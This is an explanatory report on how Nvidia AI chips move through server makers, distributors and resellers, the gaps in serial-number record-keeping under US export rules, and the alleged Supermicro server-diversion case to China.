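# Server makers, distributors and resellers as weak links in the AI chip chain of custody

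## How does an AI chip get from its maker to a data centre?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the calculations for training and running AI models. Most in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, whose data-centre models include the A100, H100, H200 and B200. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the more powerful ones to China. Officials can enforce that rule only if somebody knows where the chips are, but the chips change hands several times before anyone uses them.

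An item's chain of custody is the record of who held it, where and when. An AI chip usually goes from Nvidia to a server maker, often through a distributor or reseller as well, and then to whoever owns the finished machine. In prosecutions and investigations since 2023, authorities in the United States and Asia have alleged that servers left this route partway, many of them bound for China.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was producing about 1,000 of its newest racks a week. At 72 accelerators to a rack, that is about 72,000 accelerators a week from one product line. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has more than doubled since then, reaching $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026.

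### From wafer to working server

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory. According to the "Business" section of its annual report for the year to January 2026, it uses the foundries TSMC and Samsung to make its wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins the processor and its memory on a single base. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the final products. During manufacturing, every company that handles the chips is working to Nvidia's order.

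AI chips rarely leave the factory loose. Usually, one board holds eight GPUs with fast links between them, and a server maker builds a complete computer around it by adding ordinary processors, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's newer design is a whole cabinet, the NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and needs liquid cooling.

The difference matters for custody because an eight-GPU server fits on a pallet and will run in many existing data centres, while a full rack weighs more than a tonne and needs a building with the right plumbing. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports a related argument from an Nvidia spokesperson, who said that larger and more complex systems will fare worse if diverted because Nvidia will not service them. This is plausible for racks but less convincing for the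 older servers, which Nvidia was still selling in rising numbers in mid-2025.

Server makers come in two kinds. Original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, sell machines under their own names. Original design manufacturers (ODMs), such as Quanta and Wistron, build machines to order for other companies, chiefly the big cloud firms. The same company can therefore appear twice on the route, first as Nvidia's contractor and then as its customer.

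From there the server makers sell either directly or through intermediaries to data-centre operators around the world, as Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, described the trade. Several sorts of company can stand in between:

- A distributor has the maker's authorisation to sell its servers on to other businesses. It typically buys in bulk, holds stock and gives credit. Ingram Micro and TD Synnex are large examples from the computer trade generally.
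- A reseller, such as CDW in the United States, buys equipment and sells it on, often fitted out for a particular customer. Some resellers have the maker's authorisation and some do not.
- A system integrator connects servers, network and storage into a working cluster.
- A freight forwarder arranges transport and customs papers without ever owning the goods.

At the data centre, technicians mount the servers, cable them and connect power. Many data-centre firms rent floor space and electricity to other companies, so the owner of the building may not own the servers in it. The servers' owner may not be their user either, because cloud companies buy accelerators to rent out by the hour or the year. CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle and Nebius were receiving Nvidia's latest racks in November 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's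 summary of a company filing.

An analyst on Nvidia's August 2025 call said it takes twelve months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a rack, not counting any time in a distributor's warehouse. Serial numbers, invoices and shipping papers accumulate along the way, but no single company holds all of them.

### Why Nvidia often has no contract with the user

Nvidia's accounts divide its customers into direct customers, who buy from Nvidia itself, and indirect customers, who buy its products through direct customers. Server makers, distributors and system integrators are direct customers, as are some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers include other cloud companies, ordinary businesses and public bodies. In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia got 54% of its revenue from three direct customers, which it did not name.

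Each sale is a separate contract that binds only its two parties. Suppose Nvidia sells boards to a server maker, which sells servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to a cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory. Nvidia is then five contracts away from the people using its chips. It can ask the server maker to investigate, but the server maker is itself four contracts away. This is consistent with a December 2024 report by *The Information*, relayed by Gao and Hawkins, that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought.

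In its accounts, Nvidia can state exactly what it sold to a direct customer, but it has to estimate sales to an indirect customer from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Companies that rent computing from Nvidia's customers are a further step removed. Nvidia estimated that one such AI company, also unnamed, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia still knows who some of its end users are. Its engineers help large cloud companies and some businesses design and tune their installations, regardless of who sold them the hardware, and a buyer of 50,000 accelerators is hard to overlook. Problems are more likely with buyers of a few dozen or a few hundred servers. Nvidia does not publish revenue by size of buyer, but its data-centre revenue from customers other than the largest internet companies (smaller cloud firms, industry and other enterprises)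 was $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026. This revenue had almost tripled in a year, growing faster than the data-centre business as a whole.

### Four places that one sale can involve

A server can be invoiced to an address in one country, located in a second, owned by a company with headquarters in a third and used remotely from a fourth. In an invented but ordinary case, a Californian cloud company pays for servers through its Singapore subsidiary. A Taiwanese manufacturer ships them to a data centre in Malaysia, and the cloud company rents them to a laboratory in France. Any of these countries could appear in statistics about the sale, although the chips are only in Malaysia.

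This confusion has caused the most trouble in Singapore. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a new AI model in early 2025, people asked whether it had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Part of the suspicion rested on Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore made up about 22% of revenue for the quarter to October 2024. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) cited Nvidia's statement in the same accounts that most shipments associated with that revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were insignificant.

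Later that month, Tan See Leng told parliament that the 22% reflected where Nvidia's customers received the bill, and that goods worth less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue physically entered Singapore in that quarter, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Both percentages are shares of worldwide revenue, so more than nine-tenths of the goods billed to Singapore, by value, never went there. Global companies commonly run their purchasing through one hub. The chips that did arrive went mainly to large enterprises and the Singapore government, according to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025).

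Later figures follow the same pattern. NBC Miami put Singapore's share for fiscal 2025 at 18% by billing and less than 2% by shipment. In the quarter to July 2025, the billed share was again 22%, and Kress told investors that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore. Nvidia's quarterly report, quoted by Wccftech, described the products as "almost always shipped elsewhere".

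There is no newer figure of this kind. Nvidia has sorted revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters since the quarter ending in October 2025, as *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, explains. Singapore's 22% share of revenue in the July 2025 quarter was worth about $10 billion. When Nvidia reclassified the same sales by headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $959 million.

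The newer method also has gaps, because it attributes revenue to the places where direct customers have their headquarters, and many of those customers build servers for somebody else. For the quarter to July 2026, it attributed $60.1 billion to the United States, $27.0 billion to Taiwan, $7.9 billion to China (with Hong Kong) and $1.3 billion to everywhere else. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% could have been worth as much as $10 billion, and the note does not break it down by country. The China figure needs similar care, because it was $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, when Nvidia shipped no data-centre chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China.

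The 22% was therefore never good evidence of smuggling, but the "less than 1%" does not rule it out. Even a small share of Nvidia's sales is a lot of hardware. In fiscal 2025, 2% of its revenue was $2.6 billion. The ministry's figure also covers products "sold by Nvidia", which may not include servers that Dell or Super Micro built elsewhere and sold to a Singapore buyer. Two weeks after the ministers spoke, Singapore's law minister described a fraud investigation into Dell and Super Micro servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further.

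### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on commercial goods with military uses. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. Nvidia has complained about conditions on how customers install, maintain and use its products.

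American export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. Sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export, sending it on from Malaysia to China is a re-export, and passing it to a different user or use within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Re-exports and in-country transfers can need a licence just as exports can, even when everyone involved is foreign. Other governments do not have to help enforce these rules. Singapore's ministers said that their country has no legal obligation to enforce another state's unilateral controls, although its customs service co-operates with American investigators.

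The end user is the party that will operate the hardware, as opposed to the firms that buy, store or ship it along the way. Sellers mostly rely on the buyer to tell them who that is. In one case that Gerut described, US authorities allege that three people faked end-user certifications to make servers meant for China appear to be for customers in Thailand. The government tests such statements through end-use checks, in which officials visit the site to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared. A check made after delivery is also called a post-shipment verification.

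Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its technical performance, including its processing power, that power relative to the chip's size, and the speed at which it exchanges data with memory and with other chips. Putting the chip on a board or in a server does not free it from control. Nvidia's annual report and Gerut's article between them give the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | The US government requires a licence to send A100 and H100 chips, and systems containing them, to China and Russia |
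| October 2022 | BIS issues broad controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them |
| July 2023 | The requirement reaches some A100 and H100 sales to other regions, including parts of the Middle East |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had made for China, and the list of destinations grows to include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam |
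| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule proposes licences worldwide, with countries in three tiers; in May the government announces that it will withdraw the rule |
| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, needs a licence |
| August 2025 | The government licenses some H20 sales to China, which bring Nvidia about $60 million |
| February 2026 | The government licenses small quantities of the H200 for named customers in China |

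The October 2023 rules also require a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. The invoice address alone doesn't show whether a sale needs a licence. Remote use is a harder case, because a customer in China who rents a server in Malaysia moves no hardware.

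Lawful sales to China had hardly begun when a further licence rule came in November 2026. An H200 for a Chinese customer must first enter the United States for inspection, where it incurs a 25% tariff. By the end of April 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing under the H200 licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

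## Who records the individual unit, and where does that record stop?

Every data-centre GPU leaves the factory with its own serial number, as does the server built around it. But the general US export rules do not require anyone to put those numbers on an export filing or give them to the next buyer. Whether investigators can trace a unit after its first sale therefore depends mostly on what the companies that handle it choose to record and share.

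Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that selling through computer makers makes it hard to monitor where the company's chips go, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). If somebody else finds a chip, Nvidia should still be able to use its serial number to identify the company that bought it.

### What each company writes down

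The table describes ordinary commercial practice, which varies a good deal, especially among distributors and resellers. The last column covers only US export law.

| Holder | Usual record | Serial number or quantity? | Who can see it | How long US export law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | GPU and board numbers, and the direct customer | Serial number | Nvidia, and the customer for its own units | Five years for papers about an export; no general rule for factory data |
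| Server maker | Which GPUs and board went into which chassis, and who bought the server | Serial number | The server maker, and Nvidia if it asks and the maker agrees | Five years for papers about an export |
| Distributor | Invoices and stock lists, sometimes with a scan of each chassis | Both, but rarely down to the GPU | The distributor and its trading partners | Five years, if US rules reach the distributor |
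| Reseller | Invoices and perhaps a packing list | Often quantity and value only | The reseller and its customer | Five years, if US rules reach the reseller |
| Freight forwarder | Waybill, number of packages, weight | Quantity | Forwarder, carrier, sender and recipient | Five years from a US export |
| Customs | Description, product code, value, names of the parties | Quantity and value | The customs service; in some countries, buyers of trade data | The companies must keep their own papers for five years from a US export |
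| Data centre | List of equipment and its position in the racks | Serial number, if the operator keeps a good list | The operator, the servers' owner, and inspectors who visit | Five years if it was the foreign buyer in a US export |
| Cloud customer | Rental contract, bills and usage logs | Neither; usually hours of computing | The cloud company and its customer | No export-record duty for ordinary rentals before November 2026 |

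The server maker has the fullest record. During assembly it normally scans the serial numbers on the chassis (the metal case with its fans and power supplies), the board and each GPU, so it can later look up which eight GPUs it put in which server. Repairs gradually make this record out of date. If the maker replaces a failed GPU under warranty, the server has seven original GPUs and one new one, so even an honest data centre's list will differ slightly from the factory's.

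A warranty can extend the record past the sale, but only when somebody asks for help. Dell puts a code called a service tag on each server. The owner can enter it on Dell's website to check the warranty, or ask Dell to transfer the registration to a new owner, but the server will run even if nobody does. The Next Web (2026) also reported in June 2026 that Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, which gives the people who have them a good reason never to send Nvidia a serial number.

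Nvidia's management software can list the serial numbers of hundreds of GPUs in a working data centre in minutes, without anyone opening a case. An outsider who relies on such a list has to trust whoever produced it. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, some customers reportedly copied serial numbers from Super Micro servers onto other machines, and some smugglers changed the numbers in the operating system. Super Micro replied that it follows all US export-control requirements.

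Customs records are much less detailed, but outsiders can sometimes obtain them. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company data, and identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Such work is good at finding suspicious companies and flows of goods, but investigators would normally need the serial number from another source to show that a particular server in China is the one an importer declared.

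### What US law requires companies to keep

The record-keeping rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, are organised by type of document. *Records to be retained*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes memoranda, notes, correspondence, contracts, books of account and financial records. A company with an invoice for 100 servers has to keep it. If the company also made a list of the servers' serial numbers for the sale, it should keep that list too, but the general rules do not require it to make one.

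Export law already requires unit-level records for some goods. The same regulations require companies to keep a record of the serial number, make, model and calibre of exported firearms, and exporters of used cars must put vehicle identification numbers on their US export filings. AI servers cost far more than either, but their exporters usually file only a description, a product code, a quantity, a value and the names of the parties.

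Companies must keep EAR records for five years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention*. The five years start from the latest of the export itself, any *known* re-export, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion, or any other end to the transaction. For example, a Californian company might complete a sale by shipping a server to Singapore in March 2023, and the buyer might send it on to Malaysia in March 2025. The exporter must keep its records until March 2030 if it knows about the re-export, but could discard them in March 2028 if it doesn't. A company's duty may therefore end sooner if it learns less about where its goods go.

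Investigations can use up much of the five years for which records must be kept. In 2024, the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that it suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. However, once BIS or another government agency asks for a record, the holder needs that agency's written permission to destroy it, even after the five years are up. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also said that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

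A separate set of rules covers exports that physically leave the United States. The exporter, the foreign buyer, their agents and the carrier must keep the shipment's documents for five years from the date of export, according to CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*. Under these rules, the five-year period does not restart when the goods are moved again.

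Many AI servers never enter the United States. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Singapore can still fall under American export controls because it contains American technology, but nobody has to file a US export declaration for it. The EAR's record-keeping duties cover people under US jurisdiction, and people elsewhere if a particular export rule requires them to keep records. Even when a small foreign reseller must keep records, BIS may need the local government's help to see them.

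### An illustrative batch of 100 servers

In a hypothetical example, a server maker sells 100 eight-GPU servers to an overseas distributor. The servers carry 1,000 identifiers: 100 on the chassis, 100 on the boards and 800 on the GPUs. The server maker has recorded all 1,000 and knows which belong together, but the shipping document has only one line, "100 servers".

The distributor sells 60 servers to Reseller A and 40 to Reseller B. If its warehouse scanned each chassis on arrival but not on departure, it can prove that it received all 100 servers, but not which reseller got which. If one of them later turned up in China, the distributor could only say that there was a 60% chance it had gone to Reseller A. A second scan on departure would have shown which reseller got it, and the rest of this example assumes the distributor made one.

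Reseller A sells its 60 servers to a cloud company on an invoice that lists only the quantity and price. At the cloud company's data centre, somebody removes all eight GPUs from each of 20 servers and sells the GPUs privately. The chassis and boards stay in the racks.

An inspector who counts chassis will find all 60, but one who reads the serial number of every GPU will find only 320 of 480. To identify the missing 160, the inspector needs a list of the original serial numbers, which neither the cloud company nor Reseller A ever had. The server maker, three sales away, has that list.

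Now suppose that police in another country find the 160 GPUs in a warehouse.

| Record | What it can prove about them |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales record | Nvidia sold them to this server maker |
| Server maker's assembly and sales records | The maker put them in 20 particular chassis and sold those to the distributor |
| Distributor's departure scan | Those 20 chassis went to Reseller A |
| Reseller A's invoice | Reseller A sold 60 unidentified servers to the cloud company |
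| Shipping document | 100 servers travelled to the distributor; it has no GPU numbers |
| Cloud company's equipment list | If it covers only chassis, nothing: all 60 are still there |

Police could connect the GPUs to the cloud company by finding the 20 empty chassis there. If those had disappeared too, the link would depend on what else Reseller A had bought. If it had only ever bought these 60 servers, they must be the ones it sold to the cloud company, but if it had bought 500 from several suppliers, it could have sent the cloud company any of them. None of the records in the table would identify the person who took the GPUs out, or even prove that they were removed at the data centre. For that, police would need something like door logs, messages, payments, or the servers' own records of when each GPU disconnected.

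Tracing a chip in hand backwards is much easier than tracing a missing unit forwards from its sale, because the backward search starts with Nvidia and the server maker, which have the best records. A forward search stops at the first company that recorded only a quantity, which in this example is Reseller A.

### What sellers must ask, and what counts as knowledge

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Sellers therefore need to find out which companies will own and operate the servers, and who ultimately controls those companies.

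The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. This adds checks on the buyer's own customers, so a data centre must know who rents its computers as well as who bought them.

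The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required foundries and chip-packaging companies to carry out checks. If BIS has not approved or authorised an advanced chip's designer, these companies must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. These checks help stop Chinese companies from having foreign foundries make their designs, but they do little to trace a finished Nvidia server.

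A seller's duties also depend on what it knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which the authorities can infer from a person's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate efforts to avoid them. A salesperson who suspects that some servers are going to China and stops asking questions to avoid finding out may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

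BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance does not expect sellers to investigate everybody. Without warning signs, or a specific rule that requires more, a seller can generally accept what the buyer tells it. Warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire. If the seller cannot explain them away, it should hold back the sale or take the matter to BIS. The general list includes these:

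- The buyer is reluctant to say who will use the product or what for.
- The product does not suit the buyer's line of business.
- The buyer has little business history, or offers cash for something so expensive that most customers would need credit.
- The buyer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder.

In May 2025, BIS added warning signs specific to AI chips, such as a buyer that had never received them before October 2022, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run them. Such checks are fairly easy, since an eight-GPU server needs several kilowatts of power and the electricity bill for a site running hundreds of them is hard to fake. They help less when a real data centre orders the servers and somebody moves them later.

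The guidance also warns sellers against "self-blinding", meaning steps to avoid bad information. Senators quoted this warning in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, and argued that Nvidia's due-diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". Huang maintained at the December hearing that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

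Both positions have some support in the guidance. It does not require Nvidia to interview every customer of every distributor, but Nvidia cannot ignore warning signs just because another company made the final sale. The timing of those warnings therefore matters. Huang told senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. Yet in 2024, Nvidia had reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia. The request suggests that someone at Nvidia was already worried, though it does not prove that the company knew of any particular diversion.

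### How far the duties follow the hardware

The EAR also bar people from selling, buying, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item if they know somebody has broken the export rules with it or is about to. This applies to warehouses, freight forwarders and repair technicians as well as the first seller. But a forwarder whose paperwork lists only "100 servers" may have no way of knowing that anything is wrong.

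Until November 2026, the duties largely stopped when a company rented out computing power instead of selling hardware. BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops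 use.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. All 100 servers in the example above would total 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold. The cloud company's original 60 would fall below it, unless the site belonged to a linked group of data centres that together exceeded it. A physical sale of even one H100 to a Chinese company, however, needs a licence.

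The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Whoever holds the chips may need a licence even if they had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. To comply, an operator needs good records of its customers and their owners, but it could meet the threshold test by counting its GPUs, without their serial numbers.

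Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Shipments to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements. BIS should therefore learn about many more shipments before or soon after they happen. Whether that helps it find a particular missing server will depend on how much detail BIS asks for.

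For licensed sales of H200-class chips to China, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials will probably find these customers the hardest to inspect.

A sale inside the United States can leave a gap earlier in the record. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. McGuire points out that American export controls do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States. Such a sale produces no export filing because nothing is exported. If the chips later go abroad, the second or third owner makes the first filing, and customs has no record of how that owner got them.

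### Gaps in Nvidia's own screening

By autumn 2026, criticism had spread from the sellers to Nvidia. Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* on 2 October that US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence over smuggling.

According to McGuire, who works on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive AI chips from other Nvidia customers. If this is right, the list may have worked as Nvidia designed it but had little effect on where the chips went. To restrict indirect sales too, Nvidia would have to share the names on the list with its server makers, require them by contract not to supply those companies, and get them to require the same of their distributors and resellers. Even then, a reseller that did not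 know the real end user could unknowingly supply a listed company.

Nvidia denies knowingly selling advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. The denial could be true even if Nvidia screened its buyers poorly, because a company that asks few questions may not learn which buyers are smugglers. But if a company deliberately avoided finding out, the law may treat it as having known.

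In June 2026, a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said it was unclear whether reports and indictments had led Nvidia's board to examine or revise the company's checks on customers. Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls in November, according to *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026). On 1 December, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company had then announced three new posts under Huang: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security.

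More senior staff may help Nvidia choose its customers better and act sooner on warnings, but they cannot recover serial numbers that a reseller never wrote down. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a number. McGuire argues that investigators now need to work with Nvidia and all of its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

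## How did insiders get past a server maker's own audits?

A server maker can check on its customers more directly than Nvidia can, because it has the serial numbers of the servers it sold and can send its own staff to look for them. Supermicro sent staff to check on a large customer in Southeast Asia in August 2025, and they recorded 2,107 servers in the customer's warehouses. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that the customer was a front, that the real servers had already gone to China, and that one of Supermicro's founders helped hide this.

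The case, *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun* (number 1:26-cr-00100), is before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. Prosecutors filed the indictment, the document that sets out the charges, on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later. It has three defendants:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro and was a director and its senior vice-president for business development.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office.
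- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

The indictment charges each of them with conspiring to break export-control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It also charges them with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Except for what Sun has admitted, the account of how the checks failed is still an allegation by prosecutors.

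A compliance officer who questioned one of Liaw's customers would have been challenging a founder and director of the company. Liaw started it in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. He left in 2018 after an accounting investigation, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*.

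### The alleged route

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers whose customers were in China. They directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for Company-1's own use. Supermicro assembled many of these servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The indictment refers to B200, H100 and H200 chips. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send the servers to China.

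The first two legs would have looked ordinary, because one moved the servers between two Supermicro sites and the other delivered them to a paying customer. US law required a licence for those legs too if the sender knew that the servers would end up in China, but a customs officer in Taiwan had no obvious way to tell where they were going. Once Company-1 had the servers, Supermicro could find out what happened next only by asking or going to look.

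Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which The Wire China (2026) calculated was one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned over the period. In Supermicro's fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024, Company-1 spent $99.7 million and ranked 11th among its customers (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). It must therefore have bought about $2.4 billion worth in the following 18 months.

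The $2.5 billion in the Justice Department's release is what Company-1 spent on servers over two years. News reports often describe all of it as smuggled, but prosecutors give a figure for what reached China only for the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They say at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the two-year total, went there in that time. For the rest of the period they allege "massive quantities".

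The likely reason for the hurry was the AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, which would have required a licence for many exports to Southeast Asia from 13 May 2025. According to the indictment, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he offered to ship 512 B200s, enough for 64 eight-GPU servers, by February.

These texts alone are fairly weak evidence, because an honest seller would also have wanted to deliver before the deadline. Later messages are harder for Liaw to explain. In March 2025 the same executive sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China, and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and he replied with sobbing-face emojis. Prosecutors also have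 encrypted messages about where in China the servers should go. Those could be much stronger evidence of intent, but the Justice Department's release does not attribute them to particular defendants.

### Documents, holds and leases

Supermicro had to approve each allocation of servers internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and sent false messages to convince Supermicro that Company-1 was the end user. A compliance team would normally check the buyer's statement against what the sales staff know about the customer, but here two senior people on the sales side were allegedly helping to write that statement. If a compliance officer had asked Chang whether Company-1 was genuine, Chang would presumably have said yes.

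The compliance team grew suspicious as Company-1's orders increased, and it put holds on shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed.

If the indictment is right, the compliance team detected enough to stop shipments, at least for a time. This complicates the view of David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer at K&L Gates, who told Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, that the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function". The team lacked either the proof or the authority to keep shipments stopped. Holding back servers from a customer that brings in a twentieth of revenue is expensive, and a compliance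 team with only a suspicion will struggle to justify it over a co-founder's objections.

Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers. At roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts each, the 2,107 servers from the August count would need 20 to 30 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings can supply that much power, so the capacity is much harder to fake than a lease.

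### Two audits and a government visit

The first audit in the indictment began in late 2024. The auditor was a Supermicro employee who inspected the customer, not the outside firm that audits the company's accounts. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could see. According to DIGITIMES, the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where Company-1 was supposedly keeping the servers. If this is true, Supermicro could learn very little from the audit, because one of the people under suspicion had influenced the choice of auditor.

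Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Gerut, describing the indictment, puts the number in the hundreds, while the Justice Department alleges thousands, which fits the final count better. Sun said the work would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, catered meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

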